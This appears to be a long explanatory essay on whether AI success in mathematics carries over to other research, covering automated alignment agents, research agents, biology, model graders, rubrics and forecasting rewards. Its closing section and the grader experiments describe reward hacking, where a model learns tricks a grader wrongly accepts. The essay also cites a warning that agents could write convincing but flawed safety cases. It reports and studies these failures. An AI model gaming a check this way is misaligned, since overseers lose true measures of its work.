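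*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a broader task in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents were language models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Each agent had to reduce one of ten faults in a small language model, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. It read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from a separate program and then tried again. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

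The score measured how much of the gap training had closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. It combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall if the model failed to improve on even one of them. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains also appeared in simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the methods they found didn't carry over to other tests, so a score was a good guide only if it measured the fault in several ways.

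Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers never saw their ideas tested, while an agent team's best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts. The human baseline was also weak on three of the seven faults, where no proposal that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

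Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. When the score is fast and fairly reliable, a poor first idea does little harm, because the agent soon finds out and tries another. The agents also didn't need much originality. In the work on models' habit of agreeing with users, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one approach from the existing literature.

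The same procedure worked on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 65% on a test of the ten faults. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. These figures cover only the faults that the agent was trying to fix, so the early version may have had other faults that nobody measured.

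### Open questions in AI research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took their questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Agents tried to answer the same questions without seeing the papers, and the original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

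| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Reduce a known fault in a small model | Answer an open research question |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Feedback during the work | Benchmark scores | Written comments from AI reviewers |
| Final judges | An unseen benchmark and simulated conversations | Authors of the original papers |
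| Result | Beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten faults | Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 |

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

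They were much worse at deciding what to do. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested six possible warning signs inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such sign could help. One reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents began with ambitious hypotheses much like the original authors', then dropped them after small, weak experiments. Both spent less than half of their budget for using the model.

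The AI reviewers that the agents consulted rejected draft after draft, often for the same faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A benchmark score shows which of two attempts is better, whereas a written review may list twenty faults without showing which one ruins the paper. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents gave serious and trivial complaints similar weight.

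Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a separate project showed a similar split. Models ran experiments and tuned settings well but struggled to choose the next question or abandon a dead end.

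Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of a check. Besides having a check, Chen and colleagues' task was better defined and let the agents make many short attempts. In the other study, the agents had six days to answer questions that the original researchers had spent months on. A cleaner experiment would give two sets of agents the same open question and resources, but give only one set a reliable score of its progress.

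The reviewers could see that these papers were bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that a failure that looks like success would be more dangerous. Many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise, so agents could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with errors that neither they nor the human experts notice. Expert approval is therefore weaker evidence that research has succeeded than rejection is that it has failed.

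### Biology

Some work in biology also has a clear test. A protein binder is a protein designed to attach to a chosen target, and a laboratory can measure whether it does. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed working binders, some better than those of human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that two outside laboratories had tested them but that the company's report had not been peer reviewed. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also reports that the company gave Claude Opus 5 the raw measurements from a chemical analysis. Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4%, and the laboratory's figure was 96.33%.

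Anthropic says that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where "verification is relatively fast". Its most publicised biological finding shows how much work can remain after the quick steps are done. On 23 September the company announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, which includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching genetic data, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

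The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Anyone with the DNA sequence can confirm that the pattern exists, but finding out what it does takes laboratory work, and Anthropic had not done enough of it to say. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, since they neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain the mechanism. Anthropic estimated that the search saved weeks or months of expert work, but the search didn't shorten the experiments that have to follow.

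A dispute over credit makes the finding harder to assess. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing their results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had also given Claude key findings while regularly using it for code and manuscripts. Mestre worries that this material helped train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

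NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledges earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims to have discovered only the pattern beside it and what that pattern suggests. Mestre says his team had found both more than a year earlier. NDTV adds that no evidence has established that his unpublished work influenced the result. If the two groups worked independently, Mestre's account makes it more likely that the system is real and worth studying, but weakens the claim that Claude was first. A fairer test of originality would use a system known only to a laboratory that had never shared its data with an AI company.

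Experiments also require manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time.

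Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences or materials for molecular cloning.

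The trial is relevant because the same models had done well on written biology benchmarks, which don't test whether someone can carry out an experiment. But the trial measured how well models help beginners, not how well they do research, and the models date from mid-2025. An experienced biologist working with a current model might benefit far more.

### Software that people use

Tests can show whether code does what a programmer asked, but not whether anybody wants the resulting program. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper figure, programmers would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release.

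The extra coding may have improved existing programs or gone into new ones that weren't ready, and some of it may have been wasted. The study followed people who used AI, so people may have been the bottleneck. Someone still has to choose what to build, read the changes and decide when a program is ready. If those jobs take as long as before, faster coding won't produce proportionally more software, however good the model is.

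### Theory and taste in mathematics

Mathematics has the same divide. One of its most checkable tasks is translating a known proof into Lean. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. Thomas Hales's project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture had taken about 20 years of human work. The theorems are different, so the figures don't give a precise speed-up, but the gap is very large.

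No proof checker can test whether a definition is fruitful or a problem is worth solving. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel calls the slow recognition of group theory a "hundred-year verification loop". Sanderson agrees and blames expert reviewers, who rejected Galois's papers, for part of the delay. Joseph Liouville saw value in Galois's notes some 20 years after his death, and Camille Jordan set out something like the modern theory about 20 years after that. A model trained to win approval from the reviewers of the 1830s would have learned to avoid Galois's approach.

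Group theory may be an extreme case. Sanderson points out that people could tell right away that general relativity was a good theory. Even so, he doubts that anyone could turn the quality of conjectures into a benchmark. He expects the evidence to come from a change in how mathematicians talk about AI, once they find it useful for deciding what to study as well as for solving problems.

Such testimony is mixed so far. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that after OpenAI's results, the company's Noam Brown said its Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Steven Strogatz of Cornell thinks Alpöge played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore for the Riemann proof, and compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). Both men were giving informed opinions, not reporting controlled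 tests. In one such test, experts would rank new conjectures from models and mathematicians without knowing the source of each, although the history of group theory is a reason to distrust even the experts' ranking.

Terence Tao questions whether solving problems was ever the right measure. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, he argued that it is only a means to broader ends and that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but aren't their destination. The lessons from failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution. An AI that goes straight to the answer may leave the surrounding mathematics unexplored.

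Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, explains why people have relied on theorem proving, which is the wrong measure of broader mathematical ability. Only a well-trained mathematician could prove an important theorem, so a proof was good evidence of other abilities, such as developing theories and teaching students to think mathematically. A person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly have developed theories too, but we can't safely infer the same about an AI model that proved it.

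The Riemann proof might still contain new theory. Before it appeared, Sanderson said an AI could produce a proof by connecting two existing fields, building a new body of ideas, or simply working through a very long chain of reasoning. He thought an AI able to build the right new theory would have a level of intelligence likely to matter well beyond mathematics, but he expected less from the ability to connect fields it already knew. Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof well enough to say with confidence which of these the AI did.

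### The argument that mathematics misleads

Many people infer from the results in mathematics that AI will soon transform research in general. The opposing argument runs as follows:

1. AI advanced in mathematics because cheap, reliable checks were available.
2. Most research has no such checks.
3. It depends on data instead, which are noisy and slow to collect.
4. So AI will not advance in most research as it did in mathematics.

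The neuroscientist and blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) argues in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that Lean lets an AI build on each small result with complete confidence, but scientists can never have that confidence in data. A formal proof stays equally certain as it gets longer, while an argument from data becomes less certain with each finding it depends on. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent findings, each 95% likely to be right, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are.

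The studies of AI agents partly support the first premise, since the same model did far better with a score to work towards. But both studies used a model that had already been trained, so they only show the value of a check while a model is working. The premise is also about training. Experiments such as R1-Zero give better evidence on that, because they changed the training and measured the result.

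None of these studies tests the second premise, because each research team chose its own tasks. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a known score. If most progress comes from tasks like Anthropic's training-code exercise, agents could speed up AI research without ever writing a good conference paper. Yudkowsky warns, in the passage quoted by thezvi, that the things one can definitely test include "make AI better at making AI". If progress depends instead on occasional new ideas, the agents' poor judgement will hold them back.

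Evidence from biology partly supports the third premise. Claude found its viral system in less than a day, and weeks later nobody had published an explanation of what the system does. The trial with beginners shows that laboratory work is hard to learn even with a model's help. But neither the discovery nor the trial tested whether a model can learn from noisy measurements or slow experiments, and the premise depends on that.

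One objection to this argument is that models have improved in these fields too. For example, Claude has designed protein binders that worked, although a binding test takes far longer than a Lean check and is less certain. So the argument is wrong if it means that AI can do useful science only where checking is as good as in mathematics. A weaker version still holds, because designing a binder has a much clearer measure of success than explaining what an unknown enzyme does.

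Physics is another partial exception. Neuroskeptic expects AI's mathematical skill to help physicists quickly because correct mathematics is a large part of their work, whereas a missing proof almost never holds up biologists. But a proof can show only what a theory implies. Murray Gell-Mann used group theory to predict quarks, and physicists still needed experiments to find out whether quarks exist.

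Anthropic gives a rival explanation for the first premise in a post about agents in biology. It argues that coding agents advanced faster than biological ones because software has orderly workflows and reliable interfaces, while the tools for retrieving and validating biological data are often brittle and inconsistent. If this is the main obstacle, agents should improve at biology once somebody organises the databases better, even if experiments stay slow. Researchers could test this by comparing an agent's answers to the same biological questions with existing tools and with well-organised ones.

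Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if models have no other way to become good at research. Skill learned in mathematics might transfer to such research, though the evidence is weak so far. People might also build checks where none exist now. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected the agents' weak papers consistently enough to suggest that similar models could provide a training reward. But they judged only weak papers, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

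## Can automatic checks be built for fields that lack them?

Mathematics has good checks partly because people wrote answer keys and developed Lean. Wei argues that similar preparation can make other tasks easier to check, though not always easy. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps someone mark the question "name a Dutch footballer", but they still have to research any name that isn't on the list. Researchers are now building checks for other subjects using model graders, written marking criteria, simulations, robotic laboratories and questions about future events.

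### Grading against a known answer

Outside mathematics, a correct answer is often a phrase or sentence that people can word in many ways. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 45.4% of exam questions from a wide range of subjects had a short numerical answer that a rule could check, so they used a language model as the grader. It reads the question, the known answer and the last step of an attempt, then replies yes or no. This takes less expertise than grading without a known answer, because the grader doesn't have to find the mistake in a wrong solution.

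Su and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from Chinese college exams in at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine, economics and psychology. They removed the options so that the model had to write its own answer, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 100,000 questions. They rewarded one version using a rule that checked the response for the known answer's wording, and another using a grader model with 7 billion parameters.

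| Exam questions | Before training | Trained with the rule | Trained with the model grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and engineering | 16.3% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Social sciences | 14.9% | 18.2% | 38.5% |
| Humanities | 15.2% | 20.5% | 39.3% |
| Applied sciences | 13.3% | 13.4% | 32.7% |
| All subjects | 15.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

When the rule graded its answers, the model reached 26.2% with 20,000 training questions and did worse with larger training sets. With the model grader, adding more questions kept improving the results.

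The humanities improved at least as much as the sciences, so this training can work outside technical subjects. It does need questions with settled answers, such as the date of a treaty, which rules out essays on the treaty's causes. The scores may be somewhat generous, because the model that marked the final test had also supplied the judgements used to train the 7B grader. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with that model's, which makes a large distortion less likely.

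*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to graduate-level mathematics and physics, where an answer may be a matrix or a long equation. There weren't enough problems with known answers, so the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, write them. The model then answered each problem eight times, and an answer it gave at least five times became the reference. This produced about 249,000 problems. The same model graded the attempts during training, so if it keeps making the same mistake, that mistake counts as correct.

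The training still improved scores on independent tests. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 12.5% to 22.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 18.1% to 43.6% on GPQA Diamond. Its GPQA score started below chance, so part of that gain probably came from learning to present answers properly. Qwen3-4B had already learned to reason at length, so its results are a better measure of improved reasoning. Its scores rose from 71.9% to 81.1% on the AIME and from 53.7% to 57.5% on GPQA. Polaris-4B, another reasoning model built from the same starting point, had already reached 79.5% and 57.3%, so the new problems and grader added little to what existing methods could do on these two tests.

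The choice of grader made a large difference. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three graders on two sets of problems and averaged its scores over all their benchmarks. The untrained model scored 13.3.

| Grader | Trained on contest problems with simple answers | Trained on problems with complicated answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small model built for grading (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
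| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The small grader was adequate for simple answers, but training with it on complicated answers made the model worse than it was before training. The model's AIME score fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, which suggests that it had learned to write things the grader wrongly accepted. A standard test of graders would not have predicted this. On 168 cases where the matching program and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed, human markers agreed with the small grader 83% of the time and with the matching program only 6% of the time, yet training with the matching program produced the better model.

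One experiment also suggests that questions should not be chosen just because they are easy to mark. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote multiple-choice problems on the same topics, and training on these raised the average only to 25.2. Models often work backwards from the options. Even o3 dropped from 69.1% to 62.9% on a set of mathematics and engineering questions when the options were removed.

The extra computation for a model grader adds up. Aggarwal and colleagues' program graded 8,192 attempts at every training step, or about eight million over a full run. Companies evidently accept this. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a publicly released model, reports using model graders for science and mathematics questions, with an average advantage of 2.0% over an answer-matching program.

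### Turning a rubric into a number

Many useful answers have no single reference to match. Medical advice can be correct but incomplete, or complete but dangerous. A rubric handles this by listing what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, usually with seven or eight criteria. A grader decides which ones an attempt meets, and the reward is

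reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 units, but the reference answer is to give about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose attempt A calculates 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it, while attempt B recommends 150 and explains why but shows no calculation.

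| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
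| Notes that the deficit is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 2.0 ÷ 5.3 = 0.38 | 2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49 |

GRPO would reinforce the safer answer if these were the only two attempts. The rubric also ranks two imperfect answers, which a right-or-wrong mark can't do. But the dangerous answer still earns more than a third of the full reward for competent arithmetic. Anyone who cares mainly about safety would have to make a safe dose a condition for any reward.

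The weights made less difference in practice than this example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues dropped the labels that separate essential criteria from optional ones, the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. In their most successful method, the grader receives the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula.

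Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.9% on HealthBench when trained this way. It scored 23.9% when the grader gave marks from 1 to 10 without guidance, and 31.7% when the grader could see a reference answer but no rubric. So most of the benefit came from giving the grader a reference answer, and the rubric added about four points. Rubrics written without a reference answer produced 32.0%. Rubrics written by physicians produced 34.8%, about the same as the best machine-written ones.

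HealthBench itself uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing. The trained model may therefore have partly learned how to score well with that grader. It also improved on GPQA, which doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, but by a relative 7% at most over training with scores given without a rubric.

Later work has tried to write better rubrics. The system in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for evidence about each task before writing the rubric for it. With only 1,000 to 3,000 training items, versions of an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best competing model by 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.3 on GPQA. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds explicit checks for required information to medical rubrics, because graders often gave credit for content that wasn't in the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey,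 reports that one group found that combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Grading with rubrics can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), grading for a 50-step training run cost about $12. The run went through 321 prompts five times, so grading cost less than a cent per attempt, even if the model wrote only one attempt each time. At that price, grading as many attempts as R1-Zero wrote would cost at most about $40,000. Grading long reports would cost more, and paying experts to write or review the criteria would add to the cost. The run improved the model's score modestly, from 0.756 to 0.795, on the same prompts that the researchers had used to choose the best version of the model.

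People can write rubrics for almost any subject in which they can say what they want from an answer. Rubrics are much less useful for research, because nobody can list the contents of a discovery before making it.

### Running code and simulations

Some research problems have no known answer, but a program can still score proposed solutions. Examples include making an algorithm faster and packing hexagons more tightly. The program can score even a solution that is better than any people have found. Wei calls AlphaEvolve, which searches for such solutions, a clever form of guess-and-check. It doesn't need to learn anything that applies to other problems, because a single improved design can be valuable enough by itself.

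RLVR may need millions of scored attempts to change a model, while a search for one good solution may need far fewer. The Claude agents that reduced faults in small language models made only about 150 scored attempts per fault. An engineer could run a simulation that takes several hours 150 times, but not five million times.

In principle, simulations could extend this method to much of engineering and to parts of physics and chemistry. However, a simulation tests a design only against the equations programmed into it. If those equations leave out turbulence, a model can get a high score for an aircraft wing that would fail in flight. The robot simulators described in *Labference* (2026) have a similar limit. One of them, AutoBio, models laboratory instruments and how to handle them, so it could reward a robot for moving a sample correctly, but that wouldn't show how the cells in the sample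 would respond to a new drug.

### Automated laboratories

A self-driving laboratory uses robots to carry out experiments and chooses what to try next based on the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several working examples. Coscientist connects GPT-4 to scientific literature, software and laboratory equipment. It completed experiments searching for better conditions for a type of chemical reaction, although the published evaluation, which covered six tasks, describes the system as only semi-autonomous. A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials, combines robots with older forms of machine learning.

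These systems show that a machine can return experimental results without a person doing each step, but not that a language model can be trained on those results. In Coscientist, a result helps determine the next experiment but doesn't change GPT-4's parameters. *LabEvolver* (2026) comes closer, with an agent that accumulates experience from real experiments and uses it to do better later, but it doesn't train the underlying model either. It proposes that its records would be useful data for future scientific models, which isn't evidence that laboratory rewards work.

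Much of the autonomy also comes from reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and procedures for handling errors, which a better language model can't replace. A study of an AI assistant for atomic-force microscopes found that doing well on questions about the subject didn't reliably lead to competence in the laboratory.

Laboratory results will probably be useful for guiding a search before they are useful for training. If a problem took 150 week-long experiments and a laboratory could run ten at a time, the search would take 15 weeks. Training on the scale of R1-Zero would take the same laboratory thousands of years. Researchers could instead train a fast program to predict the results and use its predictions as the reward. But those predictions would be learned estimates, like a reward model's scores, and mistakes in them would matter most for designs unlike any the laboratory had tested.

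### Forecasting questions

Forecasting offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers ask a model for the probability of an event, wait until the outcome is known and reward it for accuracy. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's real chance is *q* and the model says *p*, its expected score is

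(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero only if the model states the true probability, so exaggerating gives no advantage. The second term comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove.

The same idea works for questions with open answers, such as who will win an election. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) scores a right answer given with confidence *p* as −(1 − *p*)² and a wrong one as −1 − *p*². Honest confidence again gives the best expected score, *q*² − 1, where *q* is the chance that the answer is right. This score rises with *q*, so a model does best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its true confidence in it.

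*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested rewards of this kind with GPT-OSS-120B. The questions covered news events 7 to 90 days ahead in politics, economics, business, science and sport. Most of the five scoring formulas produced a better forecaster than the untrained model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while a logarithmic formula gave the most reliable probabilities. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports that training on real outcomes made models more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happened closer to 70% of the time.

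Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training the model to forecast events that have already happened, whose outcomes are easy to look up. The model must not have read about those outcomes, though, so developers have to use events from after its training data ends and keep later news out of its search results. This limits the supply of questions, especially about slow processes, since a forecast of the economy in 2040 can't be scored until then.

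Luck is a bigger obstacle. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has 0.22. Single outcomes vary so much that it would take about 340 independent questions like this for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

GRPO doesn't solve this by sampling more attempts at the same question, because all the attempts share one outcome. If an event with a 30% chance happens, training favours an attempt that said 90% over one that correctly said 30%. Only training on more questions can correct the error. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) similarly objects that rewards based only on outcomes can reinforce lucky guesses and shortcuts. As an alternative, it discusses using rubrics to grade the research behind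 a forecast. Rubrics can give feedback immediately, but they make the reward depend again on somebody's opinion of what good research looks like.

### Testing the world or testing an opinion

The checks differ most in what can prove an attempt wrong. The times and subjects below are rough estimates.

| Check | What decides the score | Time for one check | Subjects it could reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
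| Model grader with a known answer | An answer that somebody already accepts | Seconds | Any subject with exam questions |
| Rubric | Criteria from experts or another model | Seconds to minutes | Advice, explanations, reports |
| Running code | The program's behaviour | Seconds to hours | Software, algorithms, AI training |
| Simulation | The equations in the simulator | Seconds to days | Engineering, parts of physics and chemistry |
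| Automated laboratory | A measurement | Hours to weeks | Chemistry, materials, some biology |
| Forecasting question | An event | Days to years, or no wait for past events | Politics, economics, business |

In the bicarbonate example, the recommended dose is the one that the reference answer's writer considered prudent, and the reward doesn't depend on whether any patient recovers. If a clinical trial later showed that a different dose saved more lives, a model that had worked this out early would have lost marks. Expert opinion often rests on earlier trials, so a rubric can teach much real knowledge, but at first it can reward only what its graders can recognise as good.

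The usual reply is that judging work is easier than producing it. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see that it works. If graders can recognise better work than they could produce themselves, a model they train can overtake them. That model might then become a better grader and raise the standard for the next one.

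Aggarwal and colleagues tested part of this idea by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 hard-to-check mathematics problems, using judges that had no reference answers. Before training, the model averaged 35.2% on five mathematics contests. Training with a copy of itself as the judge raised the average to 38.8%, so the model could identify some solutions that were better than its usual ones. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the average rose to 41.9%, or 43.4% when that judge had received extra training. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, it rose to only 35.7%.

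More than half of the best result's gain therefore depended on a judge much stronger than the model. The judge, with 32 billion parameters, may have been able to solve many of the problems itself. No stronger model exists to judge the most capable models. The experiment also covered only one round, so it doesn't show whether a model that judges itself could keep improving.

Judging is likely to be easier if the judge has information the solver lacked, such as the known answer or the later outcome. It also helps if the judge can test parts of the work separately, or only has to say which of two attempts is better. Comparing attempts takes more computation, however. Comparing every pair of eight attempts in both orders takes 56 judgements.

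The advantage disappears when a claim is easy to make but slow to test, as in Wei's example of the bison-and-broccoli diet. A grader can immediately judge whether a hypothesis sounds plausible, but rewarding plausibility would train a model to produce plausible hypotheses, whether or not they are true.

### Why mathematics might be an early sign

People who see mathematics as an early sign of progress in other subjects can accept that checks explain its lead. They argue that this advantage is temporary, because developers are now building checks for other subjects, and the graders are themselves language models that improve with each generation. They therefore expect other subjects to follow mathematics after a delay. Wei comes close to this view. He is excited by a world in which "anything we can measure will be solved", but he also expects AI to stay much better at tasks that are easy to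 verify.

If the argument is right, AI performance in a subject should rise soon after someone builds a usable automatic check for it. The experiments with exam questions, medical advice and forecasting support this, but much more for answering questions than for doing research, because most used fairly small models and some of the tests closely resembled the training.

Better models should also make better graders. On the 168 disputed answers, agreement with human markers rose from 92.3% for a grader with 4 billion parameters to 95.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. But a better grader doesn't always train a better model. As a judge without reference answers, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse than the smaller Qwen3-32B.

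Another prediction is that each new generation of general-purpose models should improve at subjects with slow or noisy checks. The evidence from forecasting is mixed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from prediction markets, without letting them search for information. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always giving the overall share of events that happened as the probability would have scored about 0.216. Newer or more expensive versions of Claude were not significantly better than the others.

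In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, larger models beat smaller ones from the same family, and the newest model did best. These models could use research gathered beforehand, so newer models may have become better at finding or using evidence without having better intuitions about the future. Neither result is a clean test of the early-sign argument, because the argument implies improvement only once developers train on a suitable check, and companies seldom publish whether they have trained on forecasting.

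The boldest prediction is that progress in biology and chemistry will speed up once laboratory results can serve as rewards. Nobody can test this until a team trains a model on such results and compares it with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

Most of the new checks need answers people already have. The best rubrics came from reference answers, and graders are most reliable when they can see one. Models trained with these checks may still solve new problems, since R1-Zero also trained on solved problems, and models of that general kind went on to solve open ones. But while Lean can check a model's proof of a new theorem, medical rubrics can't show whether a new treatment works. That still requires a clinical trial, which takes as long as it did before.

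The argument also becomes hard to refute if the delay can be any length. Slow progress in biology in 2028 would fit a delay of three years, a delay of ten years or a permanent one. To make a testable prediction, the argument's supporters would have to name a subject, the check they expect it to get and a date by which models trained with that check should produce results specialists consider important.

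## What happens when a model is trained against a check that can be fooled?

Most of the checks that researchers are building for other subjects accept some wrong work. Developers can estimate how often this happens by having experts re-mark a sample of attempts before training. That estimate soon goes out of date because training makes every accepted attempt more likely, including the wrong ones. The model then makes more of the mistakes that the check misses and fewer of those it catches, so the false-positive rate rises even though the check hasn't changed.

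The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model can either try to solve a problem honestly or use a trick, such as a phrase that the grader wrongly accepts as a correct answer. The grader marks honest work perfectly but always accepts the trick, which never gives a right answer. At first the model uses the trick in 1% of its attempts, and 40% of its honest attempts succeed. Each round of training multiplies the odds that the model uses the trick by the trick's average reward divided by the average reward for honest work. Each round also raises the success rate of honest attempts by five percentage points.

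| Round | Attempts using the trick | Honest attempts that succeed | Measured reward | True accuracy | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 40% | 41% | 40% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 53% | 47% | 10% |
| 4 | 17% | 60% | 67% | 50% | 34% |
| 6 | 34% | 70% | 80% | 46% | 64% |
| 8 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 40% | 83% |
| 10 | 59% | 90% | 96% | 37% | 94% |

By round 10 the measured reward is nearly perfect, but the model gives fewer right answers than it did before training. Although it has become much better at solving problems, it more often fools the check instead. This trick spreads because it earns more reward than trying to solve the problem, so it spreads fastest on hard problems, where real attempts seldom succeed.

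The damage also depends on how common the trick is at the start. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when half of the accepted attempts initially used the trick, acceptance rose while correctness fell. When only a tenth did, both rose throughout the experiment.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

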